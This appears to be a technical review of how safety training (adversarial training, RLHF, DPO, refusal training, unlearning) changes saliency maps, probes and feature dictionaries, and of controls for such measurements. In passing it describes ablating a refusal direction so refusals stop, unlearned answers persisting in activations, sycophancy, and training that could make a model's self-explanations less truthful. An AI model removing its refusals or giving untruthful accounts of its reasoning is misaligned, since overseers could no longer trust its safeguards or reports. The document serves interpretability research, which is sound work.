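# Does Safety Training Make AI Models More or Less Explainable?

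## Safety training and the tools for explaining a model

Safety training is any training meant to make an AI model safer. Adversarial training hardens a model, usually an image classifier, against inputs altered to fool it. Preference training moves a language model toward answers that people rate higher. Refusal training gets it to decline dangerous requests, and unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from it. Explainability research tries to find out how a model arrives at its outputs. Its tools include saliency maps (pictures of which pixels matter to a prediction) and probes (small classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output). Safety training changes the model's weights, which affect everything these tools measure, so the model can look easier or harder to explain afterward.

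The meaning of such a change is often unclear. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew saliency maps for image classifiers in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The maps looked like noise for ordinary classifiers, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would also point to. This looks like a gain in explainability, because a viewer can see at a glance what the prediction seems to depend on.

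The other case comes from unlearning. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked a language model what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, according to Elton John. The right answer is 2005. After unlearning, the model answered 2004, but a probe trained on its activations three layers below the output still produced 2005. This looks like a gap between the model's answer and the information in its activations.

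### What each kind of training optimizes

Adversarial training addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers: a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the remedy as one objective:

> min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, which is higher when the model does worse. The inner part finds the change δ, no bigger than the limit ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss on these changed images low, averaged over the training data (E).

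The attack takes several small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, and, if necessary, brings the image back within the limit. The model is then trained on the altered image as usual. The limits are tight. In one version for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, Tsipras and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 4/255 of its range.

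A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Later training stages turn it into a post-trained model. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on example answers that show the desired behavior.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The SFT model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model r, then learns scores that reproduce those choices, on the assumption that

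> P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

> E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

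Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, aims at the same goal without a separate reward model. They showed that the best solution of the RLHF objective fixes the reward of an answer as β log(p/p₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two answers to one prompt. The loss on a pair is then

> −log σ( β log[p(y₊|x)/p₀(y₊|x)] − β log[p(y₋|x)/p₀(y₋|x)] )

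with y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of y₊ relative to y₋, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Nothing in either formula concerns safety as such. RLHF and DPO become safety training when the people making the comparisons favor harmless answers.

Refusal training can be as simple as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with refusals as the targets. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses only 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 benign instructions with ordinary answers, which discourage the model from refusing everything. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a larger mixture of 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Unusually, its training procedure also suppresses the model's existing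 refusal mechanism, so the model must build another one to refuse.

Traditional refusal training teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused the same question when it was worded more suspiciously. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward of h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A partial answer that stays within the rules can then receive a good reward, as can a refusal that offers alternatives. Much interpretability work on refusal concerns models with the older, sharper boundary between answering and refusing, and its findings may not fully apply to models trained with the newer reward.

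Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like the retrained baseline, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper approximations. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest, gradient ascent, which reverses training by minimizing log p(y|x) on the forget set. Because this loss has no lower bound, the updates continue after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model soon produces gibberish. Many methods therefore add an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

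Zhang and colleagues' own method, NPO, borrows from DPO. It treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, which gives the loss

> (2/β) · log( 1 + [p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]^β )

where p₀ is now the model before unlearning. As p falls below p₀ the push fades, so the model breaks down much more slowly. In the limit of β near zero, the updates become those of gradient ascent again.

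*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) defined its loss on the activations of one layer instead of on output probabilities. For hazardous text, the loss pulls the activations toward their original values plus an extra vector. That vector is the activations for a prompt beginning "You are a novice at" minus those for the matching expert prompt. For ordinary text, a second term keeps the activations at their original values. The better-known variant, RMU, steers the activations for hazardous text toward random targets, according to the survey of methods in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026). In a related method that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examines, the random vector has to stay fixed. When a new vector was used at every step, the updates undid one another and the model did not forget.

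These objectives differ in how directly they act on what an explanation tool measures. Adversarial attacks follow the input gradient, which the most common saliency map plots. Activation-based unlearning changes the vectors that a probe takes as input. RLHF, DPO, gradient ascent and NPO act only on output probabilities and don't directly constrain the activations.

### The instruments

An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for an output among parts of the input. The simplest attribution comes from the input gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F is the model's score for some output and xᵢ is one pixel. (Tsipras and colleagues took the gradient of the loss, which serves the same purpose.) In a photograph of a dog, a large value at the edge of an ear means a slight change in that pixel would change the "dog" score a lot. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation Meets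 Safety*, a survey of such methods, that for language models the gradient is taken with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens.

A gradient describes only tiny changes around the actual input, and that can mislead. Suppose a score rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though x is the whole reason why the score is high. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image:

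> IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the score. However, this method requires choosing a baseline, and a different baseline can give a different attribution.

A linear probe reads activations instead of inputs. It takes the activation vector h at some layer and computes

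> p = σ( w · h + b )

where logistic regression fits the weights w and the offset b to labeled examples. A probe might, for instance, take the activations for "The city of New York is in the United States" and return the probability that the statement is true. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes the standard caution that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the property.

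Probes don't have to be linear classifiers. Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a copy of the model's output layer to each earlier layer, so that each copy could write out whole answers. They fitted the copies on one part of the forget set and tested them on another. The split matters because a probe trained on the test answers could simply repeat them.

One can also find a direction in activation space without fitting anything. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, averaged the activations over true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

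> t = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements

They then used t as the weights of a probe, p = σ(h · t). They found a refusal direction r by the same subtraction, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. An experimenter can also test r by adding it to the activations and seeing whether the model starts refusing harmless requests. Another test is to delete the part of h that lies along r, by h − r̂(r̂ · h), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If refusals then stop, the direction helped produce them.

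Probes and difference-of-means directions find only what the researcher thought to label. A feature dictionary starts without labels. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation vector from a long list of stored vectors:

> h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training penalizes the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the coefficients a, so most of them are zero for any one input. Each entry in the list, called a latent, is meant to stand for one concept. For example, a latent might be active on mentions of Paris and little else. The motive, as Naseem explains, is that networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, using overlapping combinations of neurons, so a single neuron often has no single meaning. The rebuilt vector is never exact, and anyone who reads the model through the dictionary can't see what it leaves out.

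### Five notions of "explainable"

Researchers who call a model more explainable may mean any of several things:

- Clarity: how easily a person can make sense of the explanation, for instance whether a saliency map shows a recognizable object.
- Faithfulness: how well the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output.
- Stability: whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter, or when the same training starts from a different random seed.
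- Decodability: how accurately a probe can recover a property from the activations.
- Truthful self-explanation: whether the reasons that a language model gives in words match how it reached its answer.

Clarity is the easiest quality to notice and probably the easiest to overrate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the evidence that adversarially trained vision models are closer to human perception is mostly pictures. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) separate the question of whether gradients look better to a person from the question of whether they are quantitatively meaningful.

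Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires intervening on the model or its input. For a saliency map, the common test is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and check that the model's output changes more than it does when random pixels are blanked out. Lee and colleagues point out the weakness of such tests in their survey. An input with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The counterpart for activations is activation patching. Du and colleagues ran a model on a false statement, replaced one of its activation vectors with the vector from a matching true statement, and checked whether the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

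A model can gain on one of these notions and lose on another. A clear and stable explanation may reveal nothing about the model. For example, a photo editor's edge filter produces a crisp picture of the dog that barely changes from one frame to the next, but the filter doesn't use a model. Decodability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. If the output layer multiplies some direction by zero, a probe can still perfectly read a fact stored along that direction at the last layer, even though the fact has no effect on the next token.

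Preference training can change a model's explanations of its behavior as well as the behavior itself. The people who compare two answers see the reasons the model gives in the text, but not its activations. If they reward reasons that sound right, training could make the model's explanations of itself both clearer and less truthful.

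## When a changed score means a changed mechanism

Suppose a probe recovers some property 95% of the time before safety training and 70% of the time afterward. The model may now compute its answers differently, or it may work as before but with activations that have shifted away from those the probe was fitted to. The test itself can also change a score. Many explainability scores come from running a model on altered inputs, and safety training can change how the model reacts to those inputs even if the explanation is as good as before.

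A real mechanistic change is a change in the set of internal variables that causally produce the model's output. A variable is a piece of information that the network computes, such as whether a request is dangerous, regardless of where the network stores it. If that information moves from one neuron to another and later layers use it as before, the mechanism is the same. A monitoring tool attached to the old neuron will stop working, but only because the information is no longer stored there.

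### Different scores for equivalent networks

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons with activations (s, n), where s is the correct label, +1 or −1, and n is noise, also +1 or −1 with equal odds and independent of s. The next layer applies the weights (1, 0), so the output is s and the model is always right. A probe trained to predict the label from these activations learns to use the first neuron and is right 100% of the time.

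Training could swap the neurons, so that the activations are (n, s), and change the next layer's weights to (0, 1). The output is still s for every input. The frozen probe still reads the first neuron, which now holds only noise, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A refitted probe reads s from the second neuron and scores 100%. Someone with only the frozen probe might conclude that training had erased the property.

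Training can cause such movement because its loss usually depends only on the model's outputs. Real movement is less tidy than a swap and often less harmful to the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured rotations of 17° to 35° that barely affected frozen probes.

Saliency maps have a similar problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, traced to the last step of a classifier. The network first computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is

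> p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = σ(z₁ − z₂)

so only the difference between the logits matters. Consider a classifier of two-pixel images with logits (2x₁, 0), and another with logits (2x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂). The difference is 2x₁ in both. For the image (1, 1), the logits are (2, 0) in one network and (7, 5) in the other, and both networks give the first class a probability of 0.88. But the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0) in one and (2, 5) in the other. A saliency map of the second network would mark x₂ as the most important pixel, although no change to x₂ can affect the probabilities.

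Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier, with heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those based on probabilities did not change.

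Taking the gradient of the probability or the loss instead, as Tsipras and colleagues did, removes the shared term. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this gradient can still change a lot when the loss barely changes. For example, adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as 0.001 · sin(10,000 x₁) to the loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 10. They also note that when a model is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise from training can dominate the map.

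The choice of baseline can also make integrated gradients differ between equivalent networks. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two classifiers of handwritten digits that make identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their attributions disagree with an all-zero baseline, because zero is black for one network and white for the other, but agree when the baseline is a black image for both.

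### When the test reacts to the new model

The deletion test blanks out pixels and measures how the output changes, so its result depends on how well the model tolerates missing pixels. If two models have the same saliency map but safety training has made one more tolerant, blanking out the highest-scoring pixels will affect that model less, and its map will seem less faithful. If the test instead blanks out the lowest-scoring pixels, where a small effect counts as success, the same map will seem more faithful.

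Srinivas and Fleuret faced this problem when they compared four versions of an image classifier, three of them trained with extra terms that shape the gradients. They replaced the least relevant pixels with the image's average value and recorded the accuracy that remained. Two of the specially trained versions did better than the ordinary one, but that could mean either that their maps were better or that the models were sturdier. So they repeated the test with all four sets of maps on the ordinary classifier alone. The maps from those two versions still did better than the ordinary classifier's own maps.

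Scoring all the maps on one fixed model removes the difference in robustness, but it also changes what the score measures. A map that scores well on a different network may simply be good at finding the object in the picture, and may not be faithful to the network it came from.

The deletion test can also repeat a saliency map's mistake. In the two-pixel example, setting x₂ to zero lowers the first logit from 7 to 2. This seems to confirm that x₂ matters, but the probability stays at 0.88. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

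### Steady scores over a changed mechanism

A score can also stay the same while the mechanism changes. Suppose a probe learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using examples in which only the harmful requests contain words like "bomb". The probe can rely on information about those words, which the model's activations carry both before and after refusal training. It can therefore stay accurate even if the training has replaced the computation that leads to a refusal.

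Tsatsos describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that found this weakness in probes for malicious prompts. Those probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and classifiers that only counted words did as well. Tsatsos's own probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On other prompts, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a group of benign requests that sounded harmful.

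The probes' lead over text-only classifiers varies a lot between properties and models. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word-based classifiers came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities that a query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, against about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text. Without a text-only baseline, which takes little compute, a steady probe score is weak evidence that safety training left a representation unchanged.

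A probe that beats the text-only baseline still shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. For example, if only the weights after the layer with activations (s, n) change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the output changes from s to the noise n, but the frozen and refitted probes both still score 100%.

Something similar happens in real language models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Linear probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered poorly on negated statements. Post-training fixed those answers while barely changing the probe results.

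The effect can also go the other way. When Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in reverse. Post-training lowered d′, a standard measure of how well answers separate two classes, by 0.34 on average across model families. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. This improved the answers about newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages, while what probes could read from the texts themselves changed little.

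To find where the change occurred, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and also patched activations between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, only the activations at positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, carried the new behavior. In earlier layers, the activations of the text itself did contribute in some models, strongly in one. The change was therefore mostly in how the models used the information.

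### What the controls can rule out

The basic control for saliency maps is to remove what the model has learned and check whether the maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. They also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but can't use to learn anything about the objects. If a saliency method depends on what the model has learned, its maps in both cases should look very different from those for a normally trained model.

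Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector and hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so the method can't show whether safety training has changed a model.

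After randomization, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions no longer matched the originals, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The formula multiplies the gradient by (x − x′), so the image shows through whatever the gradient is, which is a good reason not to judge these maps by eye.

Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomized. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. The logit gradient passes, yet in the two-pixel example it highlights a pixel that has no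 effect on the probabilities.

For probes, the worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity:

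| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from layer 1. Comparisons between checkpoints could mislead in the same way, because safety training could raise a probe's accuracy just by making the words of the prompt easier to recover.

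Researchers should choose what a control task randomizes based on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched in. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC depending on the model.

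*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, and it still scored 74% on random tags. The tags depend on the identity of the word, which the activations encode, so success on the control task doesn't come only from the probe. Even high selectivity can't show that the model uses the property.

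Refitting the instrument after training corrects for the swapped neurons. If a refitted probe regains its old accuracy, the information is still there and the frozen probe was out of date. But refitting can't show whether the next layer still uses the information. A refitted feature dictionary can also appear to reveal a "new" feature in the model when the difference comes only from the dictionary's random starting values.

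Scores for feature dictionaries also need a control. Typically, a language model writes a short description of each latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. A random network still passes on information about its input, and a latent that is active on just one word is easy to describe.

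Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart with another measure, which captures how many different tokens activate a latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they mostly responded to one or a few. A high average score therefore can't establish that dictionaries find something real in trained models, though Heap and colleagues don't conclude that they find nothing. A rise in that score after safety training also wouldn't show that the model had become easier to understand.

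### Intervening on the model

Changing an activation and watching the output comes closest to testing the mechanism directly. In the layer (s, n), flipping the sign of the first neuron reverses the answer. After the swap, flipping the sign of the second neuron reverses it instead. In the case that both probes missed, where the next layer no longer uses s, flipping s leaves the answer unchanged.

Redundancy makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a layer stores the label twice, as (s, s), and the next layer adds the two values and takes the sign. Setting either neuron to zero has no effect on the answer, so each one looks useless when tested alone. If safety training then removes the second copy, setting the first neuron to zero destroys the answer. The first neuron now looks essential, although it does the same thing as before and only the second neuron has changed.

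*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such problems. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently meaningful brain activity from a standard analysis. Besides redundancy, the paper discusses patches that work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. It also cites exhaustive studies of small networks that found many incompatible explanations that all fit the same behavior.

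Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better tools will find it. The paper argues that even if a network does, the evidence has to rule out other algorithms, and evidence from common interventions often doesn't. Others would judge explanations only by their usefulness. The paper argues that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison with a network known to lack the mechanism. I find the first argument persuasive as a point about evidence, but it leaves open whether richer interventions would settle most practical cases.

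In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built feature dictionaries in which they held either the stored vectors or the patterns of activity at or near random values. They then used the latents to edit what a language model had stored about a subject. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 on this causal test, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit shows that the intervention affects the output, but not that the latents match the variables the model normally uses.

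### Testing the tools where the answer is known

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the correct explanation of a large model, so no score can be checked against it. The usual reply is to build cases where the correct explanation is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Maps from the trained networks highlighted that object.

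Korznikov and colleagues tested whether four kinds of dictionary could recover known features. They generated vectors by combining 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained the dictionaries on those vectors. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The best recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

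A tool that fails on a planted case, where the mechanism is known, deserves little trust when the mechanism is unknown. Success is weaker evidence about the tool because it may depend on how the experimenters built the case, as the drop from 99.9% to 43% shows. The images with several objects are also limited because they determine only which part of the input matters, not how the network processes it.

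When comparing a model before and after training, it also helps to include a control that changes the model without changing its outputs. One can rotate a layer's activations at random and adjust the next layer to compensate, or add the same function to every logit. Any change in the score then comes from the instrument or the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations as one of several easy comparisons. Deliberately introducing a realistic change is harder, because nobody knows in advance which variables safety training will affect. For unlearning, the retrained baseline at least provides a reference for what the model should be like afterward.

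## Why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and clearer

Adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser, meaning that a few pixels have large gradients and most have gradients close to zero. It also makes them clearer, with bright pixels that trace edges and outlines. These two changes have partly different causes, and maps can become clearer without becoming sparser, though researchers often describe the changes as a single effect.

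### Early observations

In 2018, getting a readable picture from an ordinary network took extra processing, such as averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. With adversarially trained networks, Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. They attributed the result to the kind of attack used in training, arguing that a network that learns to ignore changes people barely notice becomes insensitive to some of the same things as human vision. They called the experiments "only exploratory."

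Their paper also contains a simple model in which robustness reduces the number of features a classifier uses. One feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but a classifier that averages enough of them is right more than 99% of the time. Its gradient gives them all equal weight. An attack that shifts every weak feature by a small amount can reverse these correlations, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that relies only on x₁ is right just 95% of the time, but it withstands the attack, and its gradient has only one nonzero entry.

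A linear classifier trained normally to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s put weight even on pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while an adversarially trained one put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation.

### Measuring how much a map resembles its image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. They defined the alignment between an image x and its saliency map as

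> α(x) = |x · ∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖₂

Here Ψ is the classifier's score and ∇Ψ is its gradient, which is the saliency map. The dot product multiplies matching pixels and adds the results, and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. For a given image, alignment is highest when the map is a positive or negative multiple of the image.

They compared alignment with robustness, ρ(x), the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest input that receives a different label. For a linear classifier without a bias term, the two are equal. Such a classifier computes the score z · x and takes its sign as the label, so its gradient is z everywhere. To flip the label, an attacker must move the score by |z · x|. The most efficient change runs straight along z and moves the score by ‖z‖₂ per unit of distance. The attacker therefore has to travel

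> ρ(x) = |z · x| / ‖z‖₂ = α(x)

and a classifier of this kind can't become more robust on an image without its map resembling that image more.

Adding a bias b breaks the equality, because the distance becomes |z · x + b| / ‖z‖₂ while the alignment stays the same. In a deep network built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling the image doubles every score if there are no biases. A version of the equality then holds if we use the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and its closest rival's, and treat the network as linear out to the decision boundary. If the network has biases, they add a part to the score that the alignment doesn't include.

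To test the link, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness. They used a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, which also makes networks more robust, instead of adversarial training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it rose and then leveled off. It leveled off at about the point where the biases became important, when the share of the score from x · ∇Ψ fell suddenly from nearly all to less than half.

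The link was weaker for individual images. On MNIST, the more robustly classified digits also had better-aligned maps, but on ImageNet no model showed a visible correlation. The product x · ∇Ψ was positive about as often as negative on ImageNet, so the rise in the median reflects a wider spread of values in both directions. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how nonlinear a network must be to classify ImageNet.

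They also warned against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels in an image of a digit have the value zero, so they add nothing to the product of the image and the saliency map, even if the map correctly marks the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Alignment also changes when the same pixels are stored on a different scale.

### Why the attack favors sparse gradients

Alignment explains some of the clarity but none of the sparsity, which depends on the limit on the attack. The usual limit, on the maximum norm, lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

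Take a linear classifier with weights w and a label y of +1 or −1. Its margin, y(w · x), is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the margin by y wᵢ δᵢ. The worst the attacker can do at that pixel is to move it by the full ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. The pixels don't interfere with one another, so the total damage is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, wrote the resulting loss as

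> max over δ of L(x + δ, y) = g( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x) )

where g is the loss as an increasing function of the negative margin. This is exact for a linear classifier. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, the same reasoning gives ε‖w‖₂.

The two penalties lead to different maps. Suppose every image has two pixels and equals y(1, 0.2), so both pixels predict the label perfectly but the second is five times fainter. The table compares three sets of weights that all reach a margin of 1 on unaltered images, with ε = 0.1:

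| Weights | Margin after maximum-norm attack | Margin after Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| (0.96, 0.19) | 0.885 | 0.902 |
| (0, 5) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Against the maximum-norm attack, (1, 0) is the best of all weights with this margin. The penalty ‖w‖₁ grows equally with each unit of weight on either pixel, so all the weight should go to the pixel where it adds the most margin. The Euclidean penalty depends on the sum of squared weights, so a little weight on the second pixel barely increases it. The best weights under this penalty are about (0.96, 0.19), in the same 5-to-1 proportion as the image.

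The first classifier's saliency map is a single bright pixel, and the second's is a copy of the image. The copy has higher alignment (1.02 versus 1.00) but is not sparse. Changing only the attack norm can therefore produce either a sparser map or a better-aligned one from the same data.

Chalasani and colleagues also showed that each step of adversarial training changes weight i in proportion to yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). In the example, with positive weights and ε = 0.1, the two weights grow at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 1 and 0.2 in ordinary training. With ε = 0.3, the rates are 0.7 and −0.1, so the second weight shrinks back to zero. If ε is greater than 1, both weights go to zero and the map is blank. The paper's theorem extends this to noisy data, where training on average pushes a weight toward zero when ε exceeds the strength of its feature's association with the label.

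In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern when predicting a number instead of a class. They used ten measurements, such as age and body mass index, to predict disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. With maximum-norm attacks, the coefficients were almost identical to those of the lasso, a standard method that produces sparse solutions by penalizing ‖w‖₁. With Euclidean attacks, they resembled those of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them zero. In both cases, the optimal coefficients were all zero when the attack was strong enough.

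### Extending the argument to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but for a small enough change its loss is almost linear in the input:

> L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

The gradient now takes the place of w, and the worst maximum-norm attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) gives this argument, with an approximation error that shrinks like ε². Adversarial training therefore comes close to penalizing the saliency map directly.

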